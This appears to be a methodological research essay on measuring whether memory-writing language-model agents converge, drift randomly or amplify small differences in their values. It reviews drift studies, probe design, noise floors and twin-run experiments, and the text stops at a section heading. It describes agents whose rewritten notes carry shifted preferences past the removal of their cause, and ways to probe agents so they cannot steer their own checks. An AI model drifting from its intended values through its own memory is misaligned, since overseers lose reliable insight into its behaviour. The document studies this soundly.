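# How to test whether an agent that writes its own memory converges, amplifies small differences or drifts at random

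## What are contraction, amplification and random walk in an agent that reads its own notes?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to work through tasks in steps. At each step, the model calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next action. Many of these programs are memory-writing agents, which write text in one session and read it back in a later one. This text, the agent's memory, can hold facts about a user, lessons from failed tasks, or a description of how the agent should behave. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change, so any lasting change in the agent's behaviour has to come through the text.

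Because the agent reads its own notes, each version of its memory shapes the next. Suppose two copies of an agent start with notes that differ in one sentence. After fifty sessions, the difference may have died out (contraction), stayed about the same size while random changes accumulated in both copies' notes (random walk), or grown until the copies disagree about nearly everything related to that sentence (amplification). The terms come from the mathematics of systems whose next state depends on their present one, and that mathematics gives fairly exact predictions for each case.

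### The loop

Take an assistant that makes routine decisions for a company: when to install a software patch, whether to hold a suspicious payment, which vendor contracts to approve. It keeps one page of notes on how to do the job. In the morning it reads the page, and then it works through the day's tasks. In the evening the model receives the old page together with a record of the day and writes a new page, which replaces the old one. That replacement is a rewrite, and rewrites are the clock of the whole subject: t = 20 means twenty rewrites, however many tasks lie between them. With m(t) for the page after t rewrites,

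m(t+1) = F(m(t), task, chance).

F stands for the model, the instructions for writing notes and the software around them, which together turn one page into the next. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) uses almost the same equation for agents that edit their own self-descriptions, with the agent's action and the environment's response as separate inputs. The formula in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) makes explicit that the weights are fixed and that memory affects the output only through retrieved text.

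The state m has to include everything the agent will read again, which is easy to get wrong. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe agents that keep records of past tasks and also rules distilled from those records. A faulty rule leads to faulty actions, the records preserve the actions, and the model can later distil the same faulty rule from the records. Deleting the rule does not close that path. An experimenter who tracked only the rules would see an error vanish and come back, and might put its return down to chance. (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou do not claim that such errors must grow.)

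Tallam found something similar with values. The agent's original self-description stressed caution. Tallam replaced it with one that stressed quick, decisive answers, let the agent accumulate memories while users rewarded speed, and then restored the cautious text. A second model scored how decisive the answers to five test decisions were. An agent that never had the edit scored 2.0, the edited agent with its memories scored 7.0, and the agent with its cautious text restored scored 5.4. 68% of the shift remained after the text that caused it was gone, so an agent's memory can evidently carry what it favours. The experiment is small, and it doesn't show whether differences shrink, grow or drift at random, because Tallam compared states after one intervention and did not follow a difference through a series of rewrites.

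Chance affects F in two ways. The model samples its words at random, so the same page and the same day can yield different new pages. The day's events may also be lucky or unlucky. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) measured how much of that luck gets into a note. In 256 synthetic workplaces, a scripted agent used the more reliable of two tools, and the tool failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from the failure, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and chose a tool for the next run. Across 11 models, the readers picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they had an irrelevant note, even though every reader could see the full reliability record. Chance events can also be large. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) documents a self-managed notebook in which one update deleted 86 notes and left 5.

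If the agent only read its notes and never rewrote them, m would stay constant and there would be nothing to classify. Rewriting seems to matter in practice. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) cites a result by Zhang and colleagues in which an agent's accuracy fell below its no-memory level when it updated its own memory, but held steady when the memory was frozen. This result is about accuracy, so it doesn't show that values behave the same way.

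### From a page of text to one number

A page of text is not a number, and choosing the number is a problem of its own. For now, suppose that an experimenter puts a fixed set of questions or tasks, the value probes, to a copy of the agent, so that the asking leaves no trace in the real memory. The scored answers yield one value score, v. For the company's assistant, v might measure how strongly it favours acting at once over waiting for more information. The simplest rule that could carry v from one rewrite to the next is a straight line plus noise:

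v(t+1) = c + g v(t) + noise.

Each rewrite adds fresh noise with mean zero and standard deviation s. The constant c shifts the score in the same direction every time. The loop gain, g, is the change in the next score per unit of change in the current one. If raising the current page's score by 1 raises the next page's score by 0.8 on average, g is 0.8.

Statisticians call this rule a first-order autoregression and sort it by its coefficient, as *Developments in Maximum Likelihood Unit Root Tests* (2016) does, into stationary, random-walk and explosive cases. For a memory-writing agent the cases are these:

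- Contraction: g lies between −1 and 1. Differences shrink, and the spread between runs levels off.
- Random walk: g equals 1. Differences persist, and the variance between runs grows in proportion to the number of rewrites.
- Amplification: g is above 1 in size. Differences grow by a constant factor per rewrite until some limit stops them.

(Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, uses a related scheme for text loops, with an oscillatory regime and no random walk.)

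Whenever g differs from 1, there is one score, the fixed point, that a rewrite leaves unchanged on average. It equals c/(1 − g). With c = 1 and g = 0.8, the fixed point is 5, so an assistant that starts at 2 climbs toward 5 and one that starts at 9 falls toward 5. Both are big changes in what the assistant favours. Contraction means that differences between runs shrink, and an agent can contract toward a score that nobody wanted. When g is above 1, there is still a fixed point, but runs move away from it on both sides.

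When g is exactly 1 and c is not zero, there is no fixed point, and every run moves by c per rewrite on average. This is the simplest case of a steady trend. A steady trend moves the average of all runs without changing the differences between them, so it is not a separate regime.

### What each regime predicts

Twin runs match in everything except a small, known change to the starting memory. Suppose for the moment that they even share their chance events. Subtract one twin's equation from the other's: the c's cancel, the noise cancels, and the gap after each rewrite is g times the gap before it. Hence

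gap(t) = g^t × gap(0).

In practice, twin agents cannot share all their chance events, because different pages lead the language model to write different words. In the linear model, the average gap over many pairs still follows the formula, though individual pairs scatter around it.

Replicate runs start from the same page and differ only by chance. Applying the rule t times turns the score into a sum, which *Limit theory for an AR(1) model with intercept* (2018) writes out: the starting score times g^t, plus the accumulated push c(1 − g^t)/(1 − g), plus all the past noise, where noise from k rewrites ago counts g^k times. Replicates have the start and the push in common, so only the noise separates them. Variances of independent terms add up, which gives s²(1 + g² + g⁴ + … + g^(2(t−1))), or

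variance(t) = s²(1 − g^(2t))/(1 − g²), and s²t when g = 1.

With an initial gap of 1 and s = 0.2, the two formulas give these numbers:

| Rewrites | Gap, g = 0.8 | Gap, g = 1.0 | Gap, g = 1.1 | Variance, g = 0.8 | Variance, g = 1.0 | Variance, g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1 | 2.6 | 0.11 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 1 | 6.7 | 0.11 | 0.8 | 8.4 |

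After five rewrites, the variances are still too close for a few replicates to tell apart. After twenty, the largest is about 75 times the smallest. By then, the variance at g = 0.8 has levelled off near its upper limit of s²/(1 − g²), which is 0.11 here.

The same sum shows how much the noise from each rewrite contributes to later variance. At g = 1.1, noise from the first five rewrites accounts for 63% of the variance at rewrite 20. At g = 1 it accounts for 25%, its proportional share, and at g = 0.8 for about 0.1%. *Asymptotics of an Explosive Autoregression under Dependence* (2026) gives the general result that when g is above 1, the earliest noise has the most weight.

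When an agent's values change, contraction makes their end state predictable, while amplification lets the first memories determine it. With a random walk, only the spread is predictable. We can forecast how far apart the values of a hundred copies of the agent will be after a year, but not what values any one copy will have.

Theorists of agent drift have so far tended to assume which regime applies. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds the damage from repeated summarising by supposing that each step adds at most a fixed error, so that T steps add at most T times that error. This bound holds if old errors persist or fade, but not if rewriting magnifies them. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) models drift D with the equation dD = (α − γD)dt + σdW, in which α pushes drift up, γ pulls it back and W supplies the noise. Drift then settles around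 α/γ with variance σ²/(2γ). Sampled once per unit of time, this is the straight-line rule with g = e^(−γ), which is always below 1 because γ is positive by definition. Both models are sensible, but they aren't evidence about which regime a given agent is in.

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) fitted the straight-line rule to data from conversations, not from memory-writing agents. Over eight turns of a rewriting task with conflicting instructions, they tracked how far a model's word predictions diverged from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. They regressed the change in divergence on its current level. Adding 1 to their slope gives a g of −0.05 for LLaMA-3.1-70B, with a fixed point at 14.8, and −0.43 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, with a fixed point at 20.4.

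That looks like strong contraction, but a score that varies randomly around a constant level also produces a g near 0, and eight turns supply only seven changes per conversation. Dongre and colleagues read any negative slope as a restoring force, which is correct only if the slope is above −2. When they added reminders of the goal, LLaMA-3.1-8B had a slope of −2.44, so g was −1.44. Taken literally, that means swings grow by 44% per turn. More probably, the reminders broke the assumption that one unchanging rule governs every turn, because they arrived only at turns 3 and 6.

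### Why one run cannot settle the matter

Suppose the assistant's score starts at 0 and is at 1 after twenty rewrites, again with s = 0.2. A random walk with no push has a standard deviation of 0.89 by then, so a climb of 1 would not be unusual. A steady trend of 0.05 per rewrite would also produce this climb, as would contraction at g = 0.8 toward a fixed point at 1. Amplification at g = 1.1 would produce it too if each rewrite added a push of 0.0175, which is far too small to notice in any single rewrite but compounds to 1.0 over twenty.

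The three cases are hard to tell apart from the shape of the path, especially when g is close to 1. A contracting run should flatten out and an amplifying one should steepen, but noise hides both bends. At g = 0.95, more than a third of an initial gap remains after twenty rewrites. Economists have struggled with this problem for decades. *Testing for the extent of instability in nearly unstable processes* (2023) reviews how standard tests for a coefficient of exactly 1 can lose power when the true value is just below it. A random walk also produces long rises and falls, which an analyst can mistake for a real trend (*Random walks*, 2010).

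A second run is not enough to show whether an agent amplifies small differences. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed GPT-4o-mini its own output for 30 steps, twice from the same prompt and with no perturbation. In the main setting, where each output was added to a growing transcript, about 35% of such pairs ended in different clusters of text. These were text loops without tasks, but two runs of an agent may also end up far apart by chance alone.

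A steady trend is perhaps the easiest pattern to mistake for amplification. Lam and colleagues illustrate memory drift with a user who likes mildly spicy food. One rewrite turns this into a liking for spicy food, and the next into a love of very spicy food. This could be amplification, but it could equally be a steady trend, if every summary drops a qualifier wherever the memory starts, or contraction, if rewriting turns every food preference into the same strong enthusiasm. A twin whose memory starts with a mild dislike of spicy food would help distinguish them. Under a pure trend, both memories would move toward a love of spicy food at the same rate, so the gap between them would stay constant. The gap would close under contraction and widen under amplification.

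Oscillation can be mistaken for a random walk or for a loop at rest. When g is negative, a score above the fixed point leads to one below it, then to one above it again. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found a cycle of this kind in a loop without memory or tasks. They had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. The text came to alternate between two forms, with each version resembling the one from two rounds earlier, even when the prompt or the model changed between rounds. Comparing neighbouring versions would show constant change, which might suggest a random walk, while checking only every second version would make the loop appear to be at rest.

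The ends of the scale can also make amplification or a random walk look like contraction. If v runs from 0 to 10, amplification that drives every run to 10 brings twins back together and shrinks the variance to zero, just as contraction can. If amplification instead sends half the runs to each end, the variance levels off at 25. Under a random walk, the variance levels off at about 8.3 once the runs have spread evenly over the scale. A flat variance curve is therefore good evidence of contraction only while the runs stay well inside the scale.

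### A regime belongs to a region, not to an agent

So far we have treated F as a straight line, but for real rewriting it is probably a curve. Take a scale from −1 (always waits) to 1 (always acts), leave out the noise, and suppose that a score of v is followed by 1.4v − 0.4v³. Scores of −1, 0 and 1 then stay the same. The local loop gain is the slope of the curve, which is 1.4 at the middle, 0.2 at either end and 1 at about ±0.58. An agent might behave this way if each tidying of mixed notes favours whichever side is slightly stronger, and notes that are already one-sided leave little to tidy.

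If twins start at 0.75 and 0.85, the gap between them shrinks from 0.1 to below 0.01 within three rewrites. If they start at −0.05 and 0.05, also 0.1 apart, they are at −0.91 and 0.91 after ten rewrites. The agent and the size of the perturbation are the same in both cases, so the outcomes differ only because the twins start in a different part of memory space.

A fixed point's basin is the set of starting memories from which runs end at that point. In this example, every positive start is in the basin of 1 and every negative start is in the basin of −1, with the border at 0. Noise can push a run that starts near 0 across the border, so replicates that all start there split randomly between the two fixed points. Their variance grows rapidly while they separate and nearly stops growing once they arrive.

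Even within one basin, the result can depend on how many rewrites the experimenter measures. Twins that start at 0.05 and 0.15 both end at 1. Their gap grows from 0.1 to 0.46 over the first six rewrites, because both start where the slope exceeds 1, and then drops below 0.01 by the twelfth. Accurate measurements would therefore show amplification after six rewrites and contraction after twelve.

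## What should be measured: the memory text, its embedding or the agent's values?

All of these calculations assume that the value score is already known, but each rewrite gives the experimenter only a page of text. To get a number from it, the experimenter can compare its wording with an earlier version, compare its meaning using an embedding, or put questions to a copy of the agent. These methods can disagree about whether anything has changed.

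### The text

Counting the inserted and deleted words gives an exact distance between any two versions of the memory text and takes little compute. If the agent keeps an explicit list of commitments, such as moral boundaries, the experimenter can also count the entries added and removed.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Suppose the company's assistant has the note "Hold payments above $10,000 for a second check." Adding a zero would let through payments ten times as large, while rewording the whole note may change nothing. Text can also keep gaining new words without changing in meaning. A list of commitments may not match what an agent does, because the agent can act against a commitment on the list, or drop one and still follow it out of habits learned in training.

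Still, it is worth saving every version of the text. Because the weights don't change, an experimenter with the full memory from each rewrite can restore any of those states months later and ask a question that nobody thought of during the run. (This works only while the same model is still available.)

### The embedding

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Comparing embeddings solves much of the rewording problem, but it is poor at detecting the kind of change that matters for values.

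If one line on a page of notes flips from "wait" to "act", the page's embedding may barely change. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models placed the sentence closer to its negation, and the ninth scored a tie. Even among sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the models placed the negation closer in about 23% of cases. The problem is probably worse in longer text. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "very well" to a 40-word sentence about research grants lowered its cosine similarity to the original to 0.96, while negating the sentence lowered it only to 0.98.

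The meaning of a raw cosine also depends on the embedding model. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six models on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 under one model and 0.189 under another. For each model, Tacheny therefore fits a non-decreasing function from cosine to human rating on 5,749 rated pairs and reports its value, the calibrated similarity, in place of the cosine. One such function is a step function fitted by isotonic regression. On new pairs, the average error fell from as much as 0.36 to between 0.01 and 0.04.

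Calibration makes thresholds comparable between embedding models, but it can't fix the negation problem. An increasing function never reverses the order of two pairs, so a negation that scored above a paraphrase won't end up below it. Isotonic regression can also give slightly different cosines the same score, because its fitted function has flat steps, and this could hide a small gap between twin runs.

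We also can't read the loop gain directly from a cosine, because for vectors of length 1, one minus the cosine is half the squared distance. If each rewrite shrinks the distance between twins to 0.8 of its previous value, one minus the cosine shrinks to 0.64 of its previous value.

### Tacheny's pipeline

The most detailed attempt to classify loops by their embeddings is Tacheny's study of text loops, which had no memory or tasks. He had an 8-billion-parameter model apply an instruction to the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations", fed the output back in with the same instruction, and repeated this 50 times. In one loop, the instruction was to make the sentence more fluent while preserving its meaning. In the other, it was to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea in an abstract way.

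The pipeline converts each version into a vector and calculates its calibrated similarity to the previous version and to the first one. The first series shows the size of each step, and the second shows how far the loop has moved from its start. The pipeline also averages the vectors in any group of versions to find the group's centre. The group's dispersion is one minus the similarity between the centre and the member furthest from it.

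A cluster is a stretch of consecutive versions that meets three conditions:

- Each version has a similarity of at least λ to the one before it. Tacheny set λ to 0.8.
- The dispersion of the whole stretch stays below ρ. He tried 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.
- No more than κ versions in a row break either condition. He set κ to 2. Versions that break a condition without ending the cluster count as outliers, and the centre leaves them out.

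A loop is contractive if it eventually stays in one cluster, oscillatory if it alternates among several recurring clusters, and exploratory if it shows no stable cluster.

Tacheny labelled the paraphrase loop contractive. Neighbouring versions had similarities of 0.82 to 0.95, and similarity to the first sentence settled near 0.75. He labelled the negation loop exploratory because neighbouring versions mostly had similarities between 0.2 and 0.6, similarity to the first sentence was mostly below 0.2, and no setting produced a cluster.

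The instructions clearly produced different behaviour, but the labels are less certain. The paraphrase run contains five clusters at ρ = 0.1, two at 0.2 and one at 0.3, which Tacheny takes as a sign of robustness. But at ρ = 0.1 the last cluster ends at step 47, so by his own definition the run had not settled when it stopped at step 50. He also reports that dispersion fell throughout, but the five clusters at ρ = 0.1 have dispersions of 0.065, 0.040, 0.040, 0.097 and 0.080.

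Staying in a cluster for 50 steps is also weak evidence of contraction. A random walk with a standard deviation of 0.02 per step has a standard deviation of only 0.14 after 50 steps, and more than 90% of such walks stay within 0.3 of their start. A loop can also keep changing while its similarity to the first version stays constant, just as a point can move around a circle without changing its distance from the centre. In the paraphrase run, the idea of shared emotion is absent from the original sentence, first appears at step 20 and is in every version from step 24 on. Tacheny reports only one run per instruction, from one starting sentence, so there are no differences between runs to compare.

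The "exploratory" label is the bigger problem. Once the text is unrelated to its starting point, similarity can fall almost no further, so a random walk and an amplifying loop would both produce a low, flat curve. The label can also cover an oscillation with a period of two, which occurs in Tacheny's own transcript. From step 20 to step 50, every even-numbered sentence describes reality or truth as fluid, subjective or chaotic, and every odd-numbered one describes it as fixed, objective or ordered. The cluster rule could not have detected this, because neighbouring versions must be similar to form a cluster, and here each one contradicts the last. A single question applied to every version, on how far reality is fixed, would have revealed the pattern within a few steps.

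### Asking a copy of the agent

That question is a value probe, and only value probes measure v directly. For the company's assistant, a probe might be a suspicious payment that it must hold or release. Probes only detect changes in the values they test, so a set of payment decisions will miss a change in the agent's honesty. Probes can also change the values they measure, so the questions go to a copy of the agent.

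Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, did this with 57 recorded coding sessions. They cut each session at chosen points, gave a model the history up to that point, asked it one question and discarded the branch. The questions covered topics such as the model's favourite programming language. A second model scored from 0 to 3 how closely each answer kept to the style of a standard assistant. As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length, to separate the effect of the history's content from that of its length.

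They could also measure the effect of a single event, such as compaction, in which the software replaces the history of an overlong session with a summary. Compaction closely resembles a rewrite. Across 169 compactions, the gap between session and filler changed by an average of −0.03 points. However, the models were reading recorded sessions, so their answers had no effect on what came next.

A copy of a memory-writing agent must include everything the agent will read again, and it must not be able to write to the original's files. If the software ranks notes by how recently the agent used them, the copy also needs its own usage records. Otherwise, the copy could change what the original retrieves the next day just by reading a note.

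The experimenter should decide in advance when to probe the agent, for example after rewrites 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, and should not let the agent change the schedule. If the agent could request a check whenever its notes seemed confusing, the measurements would come only from confusing moments. If the experimenter saves the memory at each scheduled point, all the probing can wait until the run is over.

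Questioning a copy of the agent keeps the question from affecting the run, but the question can still distort the copy's answer. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested the effect of asking in *Don't Ask*, using ten-turn conversations with eight models. They tracked four states, including wellbeing and impulsivity, through patterns in each model's internal activity. On replays of the conversations, they also asked the model to rate the same states from 0 to 9. Asking for a rating shifted the internal measure by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much. For three of the four states, the ratings rose over the conversation while the internal measure fell.

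These were emotional states in conversations, not values in a memory, and the internal measure is imperfect. The result is still a good reason to score how the copy handles a payment rather than how cautious it rates itself.

### How reliable is a value probe?

Two copies of the same agent with the same memory may answer the same question differently. To measure this variation, the experimenter can freeze one memory, probe it perhaps thirty times with a fresh copy of the agent each time, and take the variance of the scores, e². None of this variance is drift, because the memory doesn't change. The experimenter should repeat this with several different memories, since answers may vary when an agent's notes are mixed but stay the same when they are one-sided.

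Probe noise adds to the spread between replicate runs, and it also distorts the loop gain. Suppose we estimate g by comparing replicates, regressing each run's reading after a rewrite on its reading before. If V is the true variance between the runs before that rewrite, the estimate will on average be close to

g × V/(V + e²).

An unreliable probe makes every loop look more stable than it is. In the earlier example with s = 0.2, if single readings have a standard deviation of 0.3, then e² = 0.09. After ten rewrites of a random walk, V is 0.4 and the estimated g is 0.82, which looks like contraction. Amplification at g = 1.1 also looks like contraction after five rewrites, when V is 0.30 and the estimate is 0.85. Averaging nine readings per memory cuts the error variance to 0.01 and raises the two estimates to 0.98 and 1.06.

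If the model's output probabilities are visible, researchers can reduce the noise with less computation. Martorell and Bianchi calculated each rating as the average of the ten possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, instead of sampling a single digit.

Repeating a measurement doesn't remove errors that are the same every time, such as those caused by a leading question or a biased judge. Ding and colleagues had judges from five model families score the same kind of answers. The judges' average results differed, even in sign, but all five agreed on which models drifted more. Subtracting one twin's score from the other's cancels a constant bias but may not cancel one that depends on writing style, so it is worth varying the wording of the questions and using more than one judge.

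### The jump at the first write

In several experiments, much of the change comes at the start. Martorell and Bianchi found that their internal measures moved most between the first two turns. They estimated that wellbeing fell by 0.63 standard deviations from turn 1 to turn 10, but by only 0.17 from turn 2 to turn 10. Ding and colleagues found that the shift in style had already appeared by their first checkpoint, a tenth of the way into a session, and then declined slightly.

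*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) simulated a society of 1,238 agents with values taken from an international survey. Pairs of agents discussed topics such as water limits and retirement ages. After each conversation, a model summarised the discussion and its effect on each agent's values, and later prompts included these summaries as memory. A judge model then rated every agent's values twice, once for its first two conversations and once for its whole history.

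Only 2% to 6% of the agents drifted between the two ratings, depending on the model. Yet the share of agents with values that were both traditional and focused on security grew from 10% to between 18% and 39%. The two results are compatible because drift is measured from the first two conversations, while the growth in share is measured from the values that the survey assigned. More than half of the agents already failed to express their assigned values by the first rating.

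There are two reasons for caution. First, the second rating also covered the first two conversations, about a third of an average agent's history, so it probably understates later change. Second, the starting values came from survey answers, while all later ones came from the judge, whose agreement with human raters was only 0.41, where 1 is perfect. A judge with a constant bias toward "security" would produce the same pattern of a large jump at the start and little movement afterwards. To rule this out, the starting score has to come from the same probes as all the others.

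An agent's memory may jump at the first rewrite, because a person often writes the first page and the model then turns it into its own prose. Later rewrites start from text the model has already written, which is a different operation and may have a different loop gain.

Suppose the assistant's original page scores 2, the first rewrite brings it to 4, and the score then follows a random walk with steps of about 0.05. If we fit the straight-line rule to all twenty rewrites, the estimated g comes out near 0, because the first point lies so far from the rest that it practically determines the slope. That looks like very strong contraction, although g was 1 for every rewrite after the first.

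The experimenter should probe the memory before the first write (t = 0) and again after it (t = 1), report the difference as a separate result, and use only the data from t = 1 on to judge whether the agent converges, amplifies small differences or drifts at random. In twin runs, the experimenter should also remeasure the gap between the runs at t = 1, because the model may have dropped or exaggerated the planted difference when it first rewrote the page in its own words.

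## How do you perturb a starting memory and tell its effect from chance?

Suppose we add one sentence to the assistant's page of notes: "When in doubt, act now and correct mistakes later." After twenty rewrites, this copy has a value score of 7, and a copy that started without the sentence has a score of 4. Either the sentence or chance could have caused the whole difference, so the experimenter needs many copies of each kind and a few other versions of the page.

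### The twin-run design

All the versions come from one base memory, and each has a single change:

| Version | Change to the base page | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None | How far chance alone separates runs |
| Paraphrase | Same content, other words | The effect of wording |
| Act, mild and strong | One entry in favour of acting at once, in a weak and a forceful form | The effect of the value |
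| Wait, mild and strong | The same in favour of waiting | Whether the effect reverses |
| Irrelevant | An entry of equal length about, say, the office printer | The effect of adding any entry |

That makes seven versions, and the experimenter runs each one perhaps ten times, with the same tasks in the same order. The consequences of the agent's actions should be scripted too, so that if holding a certain payment brings a complaint, it brings the same complaint in every run.

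*Know It, Act on It* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, also wrote the same preference into memory at three levels of strength. In a twin experiment, comparing the levels shows whether a larger initial gap leads to a proportionally larger gap later. Using both directions helps to remove side effects that they share. Suppose the base runs end at 5, the "act" runs at 6.5 and the "wait" runs at 4.5. The effect of the value itself is half the difference between "act" and "wait", or 1. Both also share an upward shift of 0.5, and the runs with the irrelevant entry show whether any extra text would have caused it.

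The paraphrase is necessary because wording alone can change what an agent does. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) made five kinds of edits to maths and research questions, all meant to preserve the correct answer. Across ten models, paraphrases and synonyms changed the agent's final answer more often than reordering, reformatting or an irrelevant sentence did, by 19.7 percentage points after matching the edits for how much text they changed. A small model wrote the paraphrases, so some may have altered the question despite a check by a second model. The agents also had no memory from one question to the next. Still, a value-laden entry should count as having an effect only if the agent's behaviour differs from its behaviour with the paraphrase as well as with the base page.

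The experimenter should plant the entry once and make no further changes to the page. If the software copies the entry into every new page, it adds a push at each rewrite, and in the linear model the gap approaches that push divided by 1 − g. With a push of 0.2 and g = 0.8, the gap settles at 1, which looks like a random walk even though the loop is contracting. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) separates these cases within single tasks. Its agents saw a memory only at step 1, at every step, or only from step 3 on, and each run was paired with one that had no memory but started from the same environment seed.

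A planted entry can also have no effect. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three models a description of a rule-abiding assistant and three memories of resisting pressure. The models then made workplace decisions under pressure to break the rules. The added text raised compliance by 5.8 percentage points in Gemma4-31B and had no clear effect on the other two models. The agents didn't rewrite these memories, so the study didn't test a loop. If a planted entry doesn't change the value score before the first write, the experimenter has no measured gap to follow, and should choose a stronger entry or a more sensitive probe rather than record the missing gap as contraction.

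### The noise floor

The noise floor is the distance between replicate runs with no perturbation. It may be large in agents that write their own memory. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) placed thirteen agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7 and starting with identical files, on copies of a simulated island. Every hour the software reset the island and the session but kept the agent's notes and programs. After thirty hours, the agents' memories recorded a diverse set of activities, although nobody had perturbed anything.

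Five more agents ran with a shorter system prompt and without SOUL.md, a file describing the agent's disposition. Because both changed at once, you couldn't tell which change caused a difference between the groups. The difference would also have to exceed the spread among the original thirteen agents before you could tell it from chance.

The noise floor remains on most systems even at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token (a word or part of a word). In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), repeated runs of one coding agent typically diverged at the 5th token at the normal temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), repeated runs of tool-using agents at temperature zero differed by 9% to 14% in three models and by 32% in a fourth.

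The effect of a perturbation is therefore the distance between conditions minus the noise floor within them. Kaplanski measured this effect in text loops by inserting passages of 5 to 400 tokens. At most about 67% of the perturbed runs ended in a different cluster from their unperturbed partners. Subtracting the noise floor of about 35% leaves at most about 32 percentage points attributable to the insertion. Even at 400 tokens, only 36% of the runs both left their original cluster at the insertion and were outside it at the end. The loops kept only the last 12,000 characters, so much of the inserted text had dropped out by the end.

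Subtracting the average distance within conditions from the average distance between them recovers the size of an effect only if the distances are squared. Suppose a perturbation shifts the score by 0.5 and the replicates in each condition have a standard deviation of 1. The average squared distance between two replicates is 2 within a condition and 2.25 between conditions. Subtracting these and then taking the square root recovers the shift of 0.5. If we take the square roots first, the distances are 1.41 and 1.50, and the effect appears to be only 0.09.

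For a single value score, it's simpler to compare the averages of the two conditions and keep the sign of the difference. In the earlier example, with an initial gap of 1, s = 0.2 and ten replicates per condition, the measured gap after twenty rewrites (± standard error) is about 0.01 ± 0.15 at g = 0.8, 1 ± 0.4 for a random walk and 6.7 ± 1.3 at g = 1.1. Ten replicates are enough to tell these apart. A very small perturbation is closer to the mathematical ideal but nearly useless in practice. With an initial gap of 0.1, the random walk gives 0.1 ± 0.4, and matching the earlier relative precision would take a thousand replicates per condition.

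The noise floor, measured by reloading the same memory, is an estimate with its own uncertainty. Kang and colleagues reloaded each model with the same memory and found that compliance changed by less than one percentage point. They counted a 3.3-point difference between two models, GLM-5.3-Flash and Gemma4-31B, as drift. But for GLM-5.3-Flash, the 95% interval for the reload difference ran from −3.4 to 2.3 points. The difference between the models may well be real, but it isn't as far above the noise floor as the point estimates suggest.

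Cochinescu (2026), in *Entropy in Conversational AI*, ran a twin test that shows why the floor matters. A program around a small language model kept a state of twelve numbers, which changed with the material it selected and influenced its choice among candidate replies. Twins started from the same state but had different histories, and pairs with identical histories provided the floor. Before generating any text, Cochinescu simulated how the twins should diverge and fixed the prediction. Over 24 turns, the average curve levelled off as predicted, so the prediction would have seemed to succeed if judged by the curve's shape alone. But the estimated separation was 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.019, so the twins had not measurably separated.

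### Committees that disagree after a change of wording

*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on amplification so far. The experiment used committees of five language-model agents, not single agents with persistent memory, but as with a memory-writing agent, earlier output became later input. Each committee discussed a policy question for 20 rounds and then chose among three options. The 12 scenarios included two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance. In every round, each agent read the scenario, a table of the members' current positions and the latest 15 arguments, then wrote a new argument and gave its preferences as numbers.

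In one half of the study, Shimao and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a single graphics processor with every source of randomness fixed. Exact reruns came out identical, so the noise floor was zero. They then prepared 20 versions of each scenario: the original, 10 rephrasings and 9 that changed only the formatting. People checked that every version kept the same facts and options.

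The committees' average preferences still moved apart over the rounds in nearly all the scenarios, and the final decision often depended on the wording. When each agent instead judged once, on its own, decisions often varied less between wordings, especially in the scenarios where the full committees had been most fragile. This suggests that discussion magnified existing differences, although the pattern did not hold in every setting.

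In the other half, they used commercial models at temperature zero and repeated each run about 20 times without changing the wording. To measure divergence, they averaged the distance between all pairs of runs in each round, D(t), and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of D(t) over rounds 3 to 20. The slope is their index. If distances really grow exponentially, an index of 0.05 means growth of about 5% per round. In one health scenario the values were:

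| Committee | No assigned roles | Assigned roles |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of one model | 0.0221 | 0.0541 |
| Mixed models | 0.0947 | 0.0519 |

Assigning roles raised the index in committees that used one model and lowered it in committees that mixed models. In this scenario, removing the chair, whose job was to synthesise the discussion, reduced the index more than removing any other role.

Shimao and colleagues also cut the number of past arguments that each agent could read from 15 to 3. The index fell in all four scenarios they tested. Cutting the number to 1 also lowered the index in both scenarios where they tried it. They conclude that reusing old arguments is one way small differences grow. That is plausible, and it's the result most relevant to agents that reread their own notes. But a lower index doesn't by itself mean that the runs ended closer together, because runs that have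 fully separated by round 3 have an index near zero, just like runs that keep a small, constant distance. The agents also still saw the table of current positions, so the cut weakened the feedback without removing it.

### A positive slope is not proof of exponential growth

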